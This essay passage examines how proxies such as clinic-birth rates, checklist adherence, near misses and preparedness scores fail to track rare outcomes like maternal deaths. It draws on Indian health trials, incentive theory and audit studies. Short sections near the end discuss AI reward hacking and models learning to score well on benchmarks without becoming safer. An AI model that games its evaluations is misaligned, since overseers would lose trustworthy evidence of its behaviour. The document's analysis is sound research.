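Randive and colleagues therefore compared 284 districts in the nine states. The share of births in clinics ranged from 17% to 93%, and maternal mortality from 183 to 451 deaths per 100,000. The correlation between them was −0.11, so differences in clinic births accounted for about 1% of the variation in mortality. After adjustment for literacy, poverty, fertility and other factors, each extra percentage point of clinic births went with 0.29 more deaths per 100,000 (95% confidence interval from 0.10 fewer to 0.68 more).

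The true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates, because the 284 districts supplied only about 70 separate measurements. Deaths were so rare that the government's survey estimated mortality for groups of three to five neighbouring districts, and Randive and colleagues gave every district its group's figure. Taken literally, the interval would almost rule out a useful benefit, since even at its favourable end, 30 more percentage points of clinic births would prevent only 3 deaths per 100,000, when the average was 314. The same analysis also linked more caesareans to more deaths, which suggests that it had not separated the effects of care from other differences between districts.

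*An assessment of the impact of the JSY cash transfer program* (Ng, Misra and colleagues, 2014) followed the 50 districts of Madhya Pradesh from 2005 to 2010. The state's official clinic-birth figures were much higher than survey figures, so the researchers multiplied them by 0.61 on average. They found no significant association between JSY births and maternal mortality. Their central estimate implies that a district going from no JSY births to all JSY births would have 20% fewer maternal deaths, with an interval from 36% fewer to 7% more. This is consistent with either a large benefit or none, and the researchers acknowledge that their study may have lacked statistical power.

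### Effects on newborns

Deaths of babies are much more common than deaths of mothers, so an effect on them is easier to detect. Stephen Lim, who had led the comparison of Gavi's coverage figures with surveys, published the first national evaluation of JSY with colleagues in 2010. According to the review *Social Assistance Programs and Birth Outcomes*, they found about 4 fewer perinatal deaths (stillbirths and deaths in the first week) per 1,000 pregnancies, and just over 2 fewer deaths in the first month per 1,000 live births. Two of their three methods showed these reductions. The third, which compared changes over time between districts, showed no significant effect. IHME, the University of Washington institute where Lim worked, said the data were insufficient to show whether JSY was reducing maternal deaths.

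One of the methods that gave favourable results matched women who had received the money with similar women who had not. In *Financial Incentives in Health*, Mazumdar, Mills and Powell-Jackson (2011) objected that women received the money because they gave birth in a facility, so the two groups could differ in ways the matching missed, such as how close they lived to a facility. They used the scheme's staggered introduction instead. They estimated that, fully implemented, JSY would raise the share of births in public facilities by 19 percentage points, with about a third of the increase coming from women who would otherwise have used private care. They found no significant effect on newborn deaths.

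The two evaluations conflict less than they seem to, because Mazumdar and colleagues could rule out only reductions of more than 8.7 deaths per 1,000 births in the first day of life. They could easily have missed a benefit of the size Lim reported.

Andrew and Vera-Hernández studied about 104,000 births and found evidence of harm when they separated districts by hospital capacity. In the half of districts with the fewest beds, doctors and nurses for their population, JSY raised the average hospital's load from 1.9 to 4.8 deliveries a day. Perinatal mortality there rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 24%, but did not change in the other half. The share of children up to date with their vaccinations also fell by 2 points, which suggests that staff had less time for other work.

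Crowding probably harmed women who would have come to a clinic without being paid. Clinic births rose by 8 percentage points and mortality by 0.9 points. If all the extra deaths had been among babies whose mothers switched from home, those babies' risk of death would have had to rise by about 11 percentage points, from around 4%. In a later version of the paper, Andrew and Vera-Hernández report that the scheme was particularly harmful for more complicated births.

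### Care in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar

To study the care women received under JSY, Chaturvedi and colleagues observed 18 births in 11 public facilities in Madhya Pradesh in 2012 and later interviewed 10 staff. At most of the mid-sized health centres, one nurse was responsible for both the delivery room and a ward of new mothers. Staff said power cuts sometimes forced them to deliver babies by candlelight. Staff did little to monitor women in labour beyond checking how far the cervix had opened, and some threatened or ignored their patients. When staff could not resuscitate one newborn, the observer stepped in to save the baby's life.

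Eighteen births are too few to show how common these problems were, and the study did not compare this care with care before JSY. But the researchers had chosen some of the busiest facilities in their districts. Ahmed and colleagues found similar gaps when they observed 847 women in the state of Bihar. Nurses performed 30% of the recommended tasks in ordinary health centres, 44% in centres where experienced nurses had recently mentored the staff, and 39% a year after mentoring.

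### The BetterBirth trial

If poor care explains why clinic births save so few lives, improving that care should reduce deaths. The BetterBirth trial tested this in Uttar Pradesh, India, using the World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which has 28 practices such as washing hands and giving oxytocin to prevent bleeding. *Nurses' and auxiliary nurse midwives' adherence to essential birth practices* explains that the checklist groups these practices into four moments, from admission to discharge.

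Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 public facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for coaching. Over eight months, nurse coaches made about 42 visits to each chosen facility, twice a week at first and then less often. They encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them solve problems, but provided no clinical training and no supplies except copies of the checklist.

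Researchers enrolled 157,689 women in the trial and followed up 99.7% of them and their babies a week after birth. A call centre did most of the follow-up, and its staff did not know which facilities had received coaching. In 15 of the pairs, independent nurses also watched births and recorded whether staff carried out 18 of the practices.

| Result | Coached facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
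| Practices performed, 2 months after coaching began | 73% | 42% |
| Practices performed, 4 months after coaching ended | 62% | 44% |
| Death or serious harm within 7 days of birth | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The coaching greatly improved the proxy but made almost no difference to the outcome. The relative risk was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.18, so a reduction of more than about 17% is unlikely. The outcome combined stillbirths, newborn deaths, maternal deaths and severe illness that mothers reported. About 12% of women reported severe illness, which made up most of the total, so maternal deaths hardly affected it. The trial did not test the effect of giving birth in a clinic, because every woman in it had already come to one.

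The practices did seem to predict survival within the trial. In *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020) analysed 3,274 of the observed births, from both coached and other facilities. Each additional practice was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week. Two months into the programme, coached staff were performing 31% more of the 18 practices, or about 5.6 more at each birth. If each practice had itself reduced the odds by 22%, coaching should have cut them by about three-quarters (0.78^5.6 ≈ 0.25), but the trial found no significant reduction in newborn deaths.

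This is partly because a baby's condition affects the care it receives. Staff rarely weigh a baby who has just died, for example, so mortality was 61.5 per 1,000 among babies they did not weigh and 20.7 among those they did. Facilities that follow more of the checklist may also be better in other ways. Semrau, Miller and colleagues call adherence a valid indicator of the quality of care, and it may well help identify better clinics. But it failed the harder test of serving as a surrogate for the effect of coaching.

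### Competing explanations

Women often go to hospital because something has already gone wrong, which makes hospitals look more dangerous than they are. In *The Effect of Health-Facility Admission and Skilled Birth Attendant Coverage*, Montgomery, Fadel and colleagues (2014) compared 1,096 Indian women who died in 2001–03, before JSY, with 147,001 who survived pregnancy. Where half of births had a skilled attendant, women who had been admitted to a facility at any stage had 2.3 times the odds of dying. When the researchers compared only women who died of haemorrhage with survivors who reported heavy bleeding, the ratio fell to about 1.5, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

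Late arrival therefore seems to explain much of the excess risk, but it does less to explain why women admitted specifically to give birth had the same odds of dying as women who gave birth at home. Mazumdar and colleagues found the largest response to the JSY payments among poorer and less educated women, so the JSY studies do not suggest that the payments attracted only better-off, low-risk women. But most of the additional births took place in smaller health centres, and the rate of caesareans did not rise, so a woman with obstructed labour may have reached a clinic that could not operate on her.

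Regional differences can also create a misleading link between attendance and survival. In Montgomery and colleagues' model, as a state's skilled attendance rose from 10% to 80%, the risk of death fell eightfold among women admitted to a facility and threefold among women who were not. Some of the women outside facilities had a skilled attendant at home, but states with high attendance also tend to have better roads and more educated women. *Unpacking the null* (Delaney, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 characteristics of the BetterBirth facilities and their surroundings, including staffing and supplies. Only female literacy, region and earlier newborn mortality clearly predicted perinatal deaths.

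Neither BetterBirth nor the studies of JSY's staggered introduction showed a clear benefit. Confounding can make a benefit appear where there is none, but it can also hide a real one, for instance if officials promote clinic births most where mortality is highest. BetterBirth removed this problem by randomising facilities, and the staggered introduction reduced it in the JSY studies.

The best reason for caution about maternal deaths in particular is that they are rare. Uttar Pradesh had 258 per 100,000 births, which implies about 200 in each half of the BetterBirth trial. By the arithmetic used for the district in the first section, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about a quarter or more, even if all clinics had the same underlying risk. The trial also counted only deaths in the first week, which reduced the number further. Coaching could have prevented one in ten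 maternal deaths without the trial detecting it. This limitation does not apply to deaths among babies, because perinatal mortality was 47 per 1,000 births, or about 7,400 deaths in the trial.

Poor care is the explanation with the most direct support, though poor care has to mean more than missed routines. Before JSY, only 16.5% of the districts it focused on had enough hospital nurses by government standards, so most districts in Andrew and Vera-Hernández's better-equipped half were short of nurses too. In BetterBirth, hand hygiene reached only 35% even with coaching. Staff measured mothers' blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulphate, which prevents the seizures that dangerously high blood pressure can cause.

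Delaney and colleagues found one hint that coaching could work where staff had more time. In the third of facilities with the fewest births, they estimated perinatal mortality during the most intensive months at 17 per 1,000 with coaching and 38 without. This fits the evidence that crowding does harm. But the researchers looked for such subgroups after the trial had failed, and they left out women whom staff had referred elsewhere. The difference also disappeared once coaching became less frequent.

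### Quality-adjusted coverage

One response to these results is to count only births that meet a standard of care, a measure researchers call quality-adjusted or effective coverage. In *Quality along the Continuum*, Nesbitt, Lohela and colleagues (2013) assessed all 86 health facilities in seven districts of Ghana, 64 of which delivered babies. They rated each on routine care, emergency care for mothers, emergency care for newborns, and non-medical matters such as clean toilets. Although 68% of births took place in a facility, only 18% took place in one that rated highly on all four.

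Wilson, Niehaus and colleagues (2024), in *Delivery and postnatal care among women in 71 low- and middle-income countries*, built a simpler measure from surveys of 333,316 women. On average, 76% had given birth in a facility, but only 41% had also had a skilled attendant, stayed at least 24 hours and received a check-up within two days. The researchers scored each woman on these services, with extra credit for a hospital birth. Countries' average scores explained 37% of the variation in their maternal mortality.

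That is some validation, but it comes from comparing countries, which also differ in wealth and education. Many countries lack reliable death records, so their mortality figures come from statistical models, and any model that uses clinic care to predict deaths would build part of the correlation into its estimates. Nesbitt and colleagues did not test whether women survived more often in the facilities they rated highly. BetterBirth suggests that such a test could easily find no difference, since neither supplies nor staffing predicted deaths there, and improving observed practice did not reduce them. The same doubt applies to the 20-item index that Tripathi and colleagues validated against a longer checklist.

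The adjusted measures also give staff more things to fake. In Ghana, 75% of facilities said they always used a partograph, a chart for tracking labour, but only 41% could show inspectors correctly completed charts and a clock for timing the entries. If payments depended on the charts, staff could complete them after the birth. A clinic could meet Wilson and colleagues' standard by keeping women in bed for a day while giving them little care. Care is harder to fake under direct observation, but staff may behave better than usual when watched. Observers can also miss poor technique. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* notes that the BetterBirth observers recorded whether staff performed each practice, not how skilfully.

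### Counting women who nearly died

Another option is to count near misses, meaning women who almost died from a complication of pregnancy or childbirth but survived. The main advantage is that near misses are more common than deaths. If a district had 20 maternal deaths and 200 near misses a year, detecting a fall of a quarter in near misses would take about one year of data before a programme and one year after. Detecting the same fall in deaths would take about 11 years before and 11 years after. Counting near misses helps only if the programme reduces near misses and deaths in similar proportions.

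BetterBirth based its questions about severe illness on the World Health Organization's near-miss approach. The questions covered seizures, stroke, heavy bleeding, long periods of unconsciousness, and fever with signs of infection. Earlier research had validated them for use with women's own reports. That kind of validation tests whether women's answers identify severe complications, not whether a programme that reduces reported complications will also reduce deaths. BetterBirth could not settle the second question because it changed neither reported complications nor deaths.

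It also seems that many of the women who reported a severe illness were never close to death. At Uttar Pradesh's usual maternal mortality, the 12% who reported such an illness would outnumber maternal deaths by more than 40 to 1. In the survey that Montgomery and colleagues used, 58% of the surviving women reported some complication.

A target for reducing near misses could backfire even with honest records. Suppose 100 women arrive at a hospital with life-threatening complications, 10 die, and the 90 survivors count as near misses. If better care halves the deaths, near misses rise to 95, so the target would penalise the hospital for saving lives. Measuring deaths as a share of all life-threatening cases avoids this, because the share falls from 10% to 5%. But staff could produce the same fall without saving anyone by also recording 100 women with mild bleeding as near misses.

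Hospitals could also improve either figure by sending their sickest patients elsewhere. In BetterBirth's most intensive months, only three facilities had any maternal deaths among women they had not referred. The trial avoided this problem by following up every woman wherever she ended up, usually by telephone. If a health ministry did the same, clinics would find the results much harder to manipulate, but the ministry would have to rely on women's own accounts to decide who had nearly died.

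## Payment, audits and multiple measures

A health ministry that suspects its clinics of neglecting patients or misreporting their work can change what it pays for, how it checks the figures, or which measures it uses. Economists have worked out in theory how payment redirects effort, and researchers have tested both payment and checking in randomised trials. There is much less evidence about how to design measures that are hard to game.

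### Paying for one task when another goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect what the tests missed, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper's model identifies conditions under which a fixed wage is better.

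Suppose a midwife divides effort between completing a checklist, which the ministry can measure, and watching for signs of trouble, which it cannot. Call these efforts t₁ and t₂. They produce a benefit B for patients and have a personal cost C for the midwife. The ministry sees only

x = t₁ + ε,

where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of x. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, so the midwife would do some watching anyway. The best rate of payment is

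α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the benefit of one more unit of checklist work, and B₂ is the benefit of one more unit of watching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the midwife does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task makes the other. The midwife's dislike of risk is r.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much watching the midwife gives up for each extra unit of checklist work. The numerator is therefore the benefit of the extra checklist work minus the benefit of the watching it displaces. The denominator reduces the payment when the measure is noisy, because a midwife who dislikes risk needs compensation for an unpredictable income.

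If both tasks are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1), the midwife doesn't mind risk, and each unit of checklist work displaces half a unit of watching, the best payment rate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If watching is three times as valuable (B₂ = 3), the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the ministry should in theory fine midwives for completing the checklist. They could avoid the fine by leaving boxes blank, so the best practical payment is zero. This is true even if the checklist measures t₁ perfectly.

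The result is more extreme when the midwife is willing to work eight hours for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to divide them. Even a tiny payment for the checklist then leads the midwife to spend all eight hours on it. If patients get no benefit without some watching, a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and suggest that it helps explain why incentive pay is rarer than simpler theories predict. A midwife who cares about patients would not abandon them for a tiny bonus, so real payments should do less damage than this extreme case implies.

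Tasks can also be complements, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. For example, a midwife at the bedside taking a woman's blood pressure may notice bleeding more easily. C₁₂ is negative for complements, and the ministry should pay more for the measured task than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

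Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose grouping tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, with strong incentives for the worker whose tasks are easy to measure and weak ones for the other. A clinic could pay vaccinators for each child they vaccinate and pay midwives a salary. Dividing the tasks within a single birth would be harder, because whoever takes the blood pressure needs to act on it.

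### Distortion as an angle

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two features: how far it distorts effort and how much risk it imposes. Distortion has a simple geometry. Let d₁ and d₂ be the value of one more unit of effort on each task, and let y₁ and y₂ be the amounts that effort adds to the measure. Draw each pair of numbers as an arrow. Distortion is the angle θ between the two arrows:

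cos θ = (d₁y₁ + d₂y₂) / (√(d₁² + d₂²) × √(y₁² + y₂²)).

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, which means the measure rewards each task in proportion to its value. If two tasks are equally valuable and the ministry measures only one, the arrows are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the square of the cosine is the share of the best possible surplus (benefit minus the cost of effort) that payment can achieve when the worker doesn't mind risk. In the example, the share is a half. If effort *a* on a task costs *a*²/2, a payment of 1 per unit leads the worker to do one unit of the measured task, for a benefit of 1, a cost of a half and a surplus of a half. If the ministry could pay for both tasks, the benefit would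 be 2, the cost 1 and the surplus 1. With ten equally valued tasks, paying on a measure of one would achieve a tenth of the possible surplus, and paying on a measure of five would achieve half.

The cosine depends only on how the worker's actions change the proxy and the goal. It can therefore differ from the correlation between them in past data, which may also reflect other causes, such as patients' wealth.

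The simple cosine also assumes that the tasks do not affect each other. Budde's more general formula compares the effort that the payment produces with the effort that would be best. For two equally valued tasks, with a worker who doesn't mind risk, it gives these results:

| Effect of one more unit of measured work on unmeasured work | Best payment per unit | Share of best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|
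| Adds half a unit | 1.5 | 75% |
| None | 1.0 | 50% |
| Displaces half a unit | 0.5 | 25% |
| Displaces nine-tenths of a unit | 0.1 | 5% |

An incomplete measure therefore does not by itself justify low payment. When the tasks are unrelated, the ministry should pay the full value of the measured task, even though it loses half the possible surplus. It should pay less when the measured task competes with the unmeasured one.

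### Attributes left out of the objective

In Baker's model, unmeasured work gets no encouragement. The result can be worse in the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), where resources are limited and a person gives an AI agent an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify the conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

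For example, suppose a hospital divides ten nurses' time between deliveries and newborn care, and the value of the result is ln(t₁) + ln(t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of nurses on each. With two on deliveries and eight on newborn care, the value is 2.8. An even split raises it to 3.2. But a manager whose objective counts only deliveries will keep moving nurses' time there, because each move improves the manager's own figure. With 9.9 nurses on deliveries, the value is about zero, and it falls without limit as the time left for newborn care approaches zero.

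The theorem concerns optimisation without end. Few managers would go that far, so in practice it matters what would make them stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the objective can refer to every attribute, or if they can update it over time. To update it usefully, they have to notice what is going wrong, which is hardest when the neglected harm is rare or slow to appear.

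*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in these systems. This transparency makes it easier to predict which tasks a system will favour, but is less helpful for finding valuable things that nobody thought to include in the measure.

### Luck or distortion

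The ministry could avoid the distortions that proxies cause by paying for fewer deaths, but a small clinic's payment would depend largely on chance. Suppose a clinic has 500 births a year and the risk of maternal death is 200 per 100,000, so it expects one death a year. It will have no deaths in about 37% of years. If better care cuts the risk by a quarter, this rises to 47%. With a bonus of $1,000 for each year without deaths, the improvement would therefore raise the clinic's average bonus by only about $100 a year. To raise it by $1,000, the bonus would have to be about $9,600, and clinics that had not improved would still collect it in more than a third of years.

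Budde's analysis puts luck and distortion on the same scale. When tasks are independent, the share of the best possible surplus is

cos²θ × 1 / (1 + R),

where R is the worker's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the error, divided by y₁² + y₂², which reflects how strongly the measure responds to effort. Paying for deaths removes the distortion, so the cosine is 1, but R is large because chance dominates the count. If R is 9, this payment achieves 10% of the possible surplus. A precise measure of one of two equally valued tasks achieves 50%, despite its distortion. Paying for deaths would be better only if R were below 1. Nobody has measured R for midwives, but the rarer the outcome, the stronger the case for paying for a proxy or not tying pay to performance at all.

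The ministry could average out some of the luck by paying a whole district for its results. But each midwife would then have little influence on the bonus, and might reasonably leave the extra work to others.

### Paying maternity providers in Karnataka

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) compared payment for care with payment for results in rural Karnataka, India, between 2012 and 2014. They randomly offered private maternity providers one of three contracts. One paid for following guidelines in five areas, from pregnancy care to advice about newborns. Another paid for low rates of heavy bleeding after birth, infection and pre-eclampsia (a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy), plus a bonus if no newborns died. The control contract paid nothing for performance. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Designing Contracts for Healthcare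 Providers in India*, 38 providers were paid for following guidelines, 53 were paid for results and 44 were in the control group. Either performance contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary.

The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers one to three weeks after birth and used their answers, rather than providers' own records, to judge both care and health. They kept the exact questions secret from the providers. The contracts were void if a provider sent risky patients elsewhere, and the researchers surveyed nearby households to check for this.

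| Result | Paid for following guidelines | Paid for health results |
|---|---|---|
| Change in heavy bleeding, from 36.5% in the control group | −8.4 points | −7.4 points |
| Average payment per provider | 13,850 rupees ($252) | 56,812 rupees ($1,033) |
| Advice to mothers on newborn care | No fall | Fell significantly |

Neither contract significantly changed infection, pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths. Paying providers to follow guidelines reduced bleeding about as much as paying for results, for a quarter of the money, and J-PAL concludes that it was more cost-effective. Mohanan and colleagues caution that they had set the payment rates to fit a budget, and that a less generous contract for results might have worked just as well.

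Bleeding was less common under the guideline contract, even though providers' scores did not significantly improve in any of the five areas it paid for. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the scores combined too many actions to reveal a change in the few that prevent bleeding. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, 29% of providers in the control group stocked injectable drugs that reduce bleeding, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher in both paid groups. In the BetterBirth trial, by contrast, observers recorded a large improvement in care, but outcomes did not improve. The Karnataka trial is therefore evidence that payment can reduce bleeding, but not that the guideline scores are a good proxy for it.

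The fall in advice on newborn care looks like the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted. The results contract offered 15,000 rupees if no newborns died, partly to stop providers neglecting newborns. But providers generally thought that newborn deaths depended on what families did at home. Luck also weakened the incentive. At Karnataka's rate of 25 newborn deaths per 1,000 births, a provider with 25 births would have about a 53% chance of no deaths. Cutting the risk by a quarter would raise that chance to 62% and add only about 1,400 rupees ($25) to the expected bonus.

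Heavy bleeding is a much easier outcome to base payments on than death, because more than a third of mothers in the control group reported signs of it. But with about 21 mothers interviewed per provider, chance could easily move a provider's rate by 10 percentage points, more than the average effect of either contract.

Reports of the trial also differ on whether payment for results reduced bleeding. 3ie, which helped fund the research, says in *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India* that the guideline contract reduced bleeding by 28% and that payment for results had no such effect. The evidence for the guideline contract is therefore more consistent. The evidence that more skilled providers did better under the results contract is also tentative. Mohanan and colleagues reported in 2019 that, under this contract, providers with advanced training had bleeding rates 9 points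 lower than less qualified ones, but the journal version, by Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), says only that they "may have performed better".

### Auditing roads and factories

The Karnataka researchers based payments on what mothers told independent interviewers. Many schemes, including Gavi's payments and China's death ceilings, instead reward officials for figures they supply themselves. Trials in Indonesia and India have tested the effects of outside checks.

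For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction that government auditors were certain to examine the project. Elsewhere, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, and Olken compared these estimates with the spending the villages reported. Olken reported that the certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28%.

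This is good evidence that audits brought reported spending closer to the value of what was in the road. But most of the money that went missing without audits still went missing when an audit was certain. Officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to a kind of favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

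Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They recorded 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers introduced most of the reforms together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed.

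In both trials, a second person could repeat the measurements. Engineers can dig up a road and technicians can sample a chimney's emissions, but an auditor who arrives at a clinic a month after a birth cannot see how closely the midwife watched the mother. Audits also cannot make a weak proxy, such as clinic births, track the outcome more closely.

### Making measures harder to game

Manheim proposes several ways to design better measures and supports them with examples rather than trials. The Karnataka and Gujarat trials used some of these ideas but mostly did not test them separately.

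| Proposal | Main cost | Main objection | Evidence from the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures | More data to collect and protect | People may game them all in the same way | Karnataka used several but did not compare them with one |
| Undisclosed measures | Designers must keep replacing them | They seem unfair, and insiders can leak them | Karnataka hid its questions from all providers, so there was no comparison |
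| Randomised measures | Rewards follow effort less closely | Similar work may earn different rewards | Gujarat tested random checks as part of a package, but not random weights |
| Measures fixed afterwards | Feedback comes late | Evaluators can favour whom they like | None |
| Human judgement | Evaluators' time | People may flatter evaluators or undermine rivals | None |

Adding measures helps most when they cover neglected work. Manheim describes a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, which gives science, art and physical education a weight of zero. Even a crude measure of those subjects can reduce the pressure to drop them. But testing more subjects does not stop cheating if pupils can cheat on every test. Similarly, averaging measures reduces random error less when they share a source of error, so a health ministry may gain little by collecting four indicators from the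 same clerk. The average of four measures with independent errors of equal size has half the error of one measure, but about 79% of it if half of each measure's error variance is common to all four.

Keeping a measure secret works best when people understand the goal but not exactly how they will be judged, as in an exam. It works less well when people need frequent feedback, because they gradually work out what the measure contains. Managers who know the secret may also have reasons to leak it, especially if their superiors judge them by the same results.

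The ministry can reduce distortion without measuring everything by choosing at random what to measure. Suppose it can measure either of two equally valued tasks, but not both. If it always measures the checklist, it achieves half of the possible surplus. If it tosses a coin after the work is done and pays 2 for each unit of the task it then measures, the midwife can expect 1 for each unit of either task, which removes the distortion. A midwife who does equal amounts of both also earns the same whichever way the coin lands. This method doesn't help with work that nobody can measure.

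Choosing the measure after the work is done gives people nothing specific to game in advance. This suits rare harms in one respect, because investigators may learn after a disaster which precautions mattered. But they may also choose a measure to justify a judgement they had already made. Manheim suggests announcing a list of measures beforehand and allowing evaluators only to drop some or change their weights, ideally under an independent third party.

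People can judge things that are hard to count, such as whether a midwife stays calm in an emergency. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy model bonuses that depend partly on an employer's opinion. Such bonuses can offset the distortion caused by imperfect numerical measures, but they rely on trust, because the employer can refuse to pay. Better numbers can make these bonuses harder to use, because an employer who could manage almost as well with the numbers alone loses little by breaking the promise to pay, so workers have no reason to believe it.

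Manheim also recommends limiting how far people maximise a measure, for example by rewarding an adequate level and nothing beyond it. But people may then aim for the limit. Airlines that had to record their crews' hours, for instance, tried to schedule them as close to the legal maximum as possible. Where every available measure does more harm than good, Manheim would stop rewarding people on any of them and use them only to spot problems, such as which staff need help from a more experienced colleague. This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage. One of the easiest suggestions to follow is to ask, before a scheme starts, how people might game it. The Karnataka researchers did something similar when they included in the contracts a ban on diverting risky patients.

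### Inquiry instead of fixed AI benchmarks

Some critics want AI oversight to move further away from fixed measures. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that regulators rely too heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, so a model can improve on the test without becoming safer in use. The paper argues that this problem is worse for AI than for schools or businesses, because people often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score, whereas developers can feed benchmark results directly into the reward that a model optimises. It therefore proposes overseeing AI through continued learning and inquiry.

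Their argument is strongest for public benchmarks that developers use to train models or choose between them, and weaker for tests that developers have never seen. Open-ended inquiry would combine several of Manheim's proposals, since investigators would use their judgement and could change their questions as they learned more. It would also share the drawbacks of those proposals. Skilled investigators are expensive, companies may complain of unfair treatment, and changing the questions makes it harder to compare models or to tell whether one has improved. None of the trials of payment or auditing tested anything like open-ended inquiry. Regulators could keep some fixed tests for comparison and use inquiry to look for failures that those tests do not catch, but both could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

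## Preparedness scores and injury rates tested by disasters

Some proxies can't be checked until a rare disaster happens. Governments have used scores for plans and laboratories to judge how they would cope with a pandemic, and Covid-19 tested those scores. The oil company BP used injury rates to judge the safety of its refineries, a measure tested by an explosion in Texas in 2005.

### Scoring countries for a pandemic

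About two months before the first reports of Covid-19, the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent and contain epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Analysts answered 140 questions about each country in six categories: prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and confidence in government. They used only public information, so a country got no credit for a plan it had not published.

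The average score was 40.2, and the report concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The United States led four of the six categories but came joint 19th for its risk environment. New Zealand was joint 35th overall and Iceland 58th.

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary review of a country's capacities in 19 technical areas. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that the JEE gives each country a baseline for measuring its own progress and was not designed to compare countries. Researchers still use it to compare them, usually by averaging each country's scores across the 19 areas. These averages correlate closely with the Global Health Security index (0.82).

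### Early tests

Haider and colleagues compared both scores with officially reported Covid-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores had more deaths, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE. After adjusting for the share of people aged 65 and over, they found no clear link between either score and deaths. Among 26 countries, those at higher risk of importing the virus from China found their first case sooner, and preparedness scores made little difference.

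The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between the index and deaths per person in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the unexpected early pattern, in which higher-scoring countries had more deaths per person, largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics.

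Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to remove such distortions. They used IHME's estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, which allow for those missed by official counts. They adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income, population density and likely past exposure to related viruses, and adjusted the death rate among infected people for age, obesity, smoking and other risks. They then compared both outcomes with 28 national characteristics that governments could in principle change.

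Neither the index nor the JEE had a meaningful link with infections or deaths per infection. Countries where more people trusted the government, or each other, had fewer infections, but trust had no link with deaths per infection. If trust caused the difference in infections, raising every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and 40% for trust in other people. That causal assumption is a large one, because people also trust each other less in countries with more inequality and corruption.

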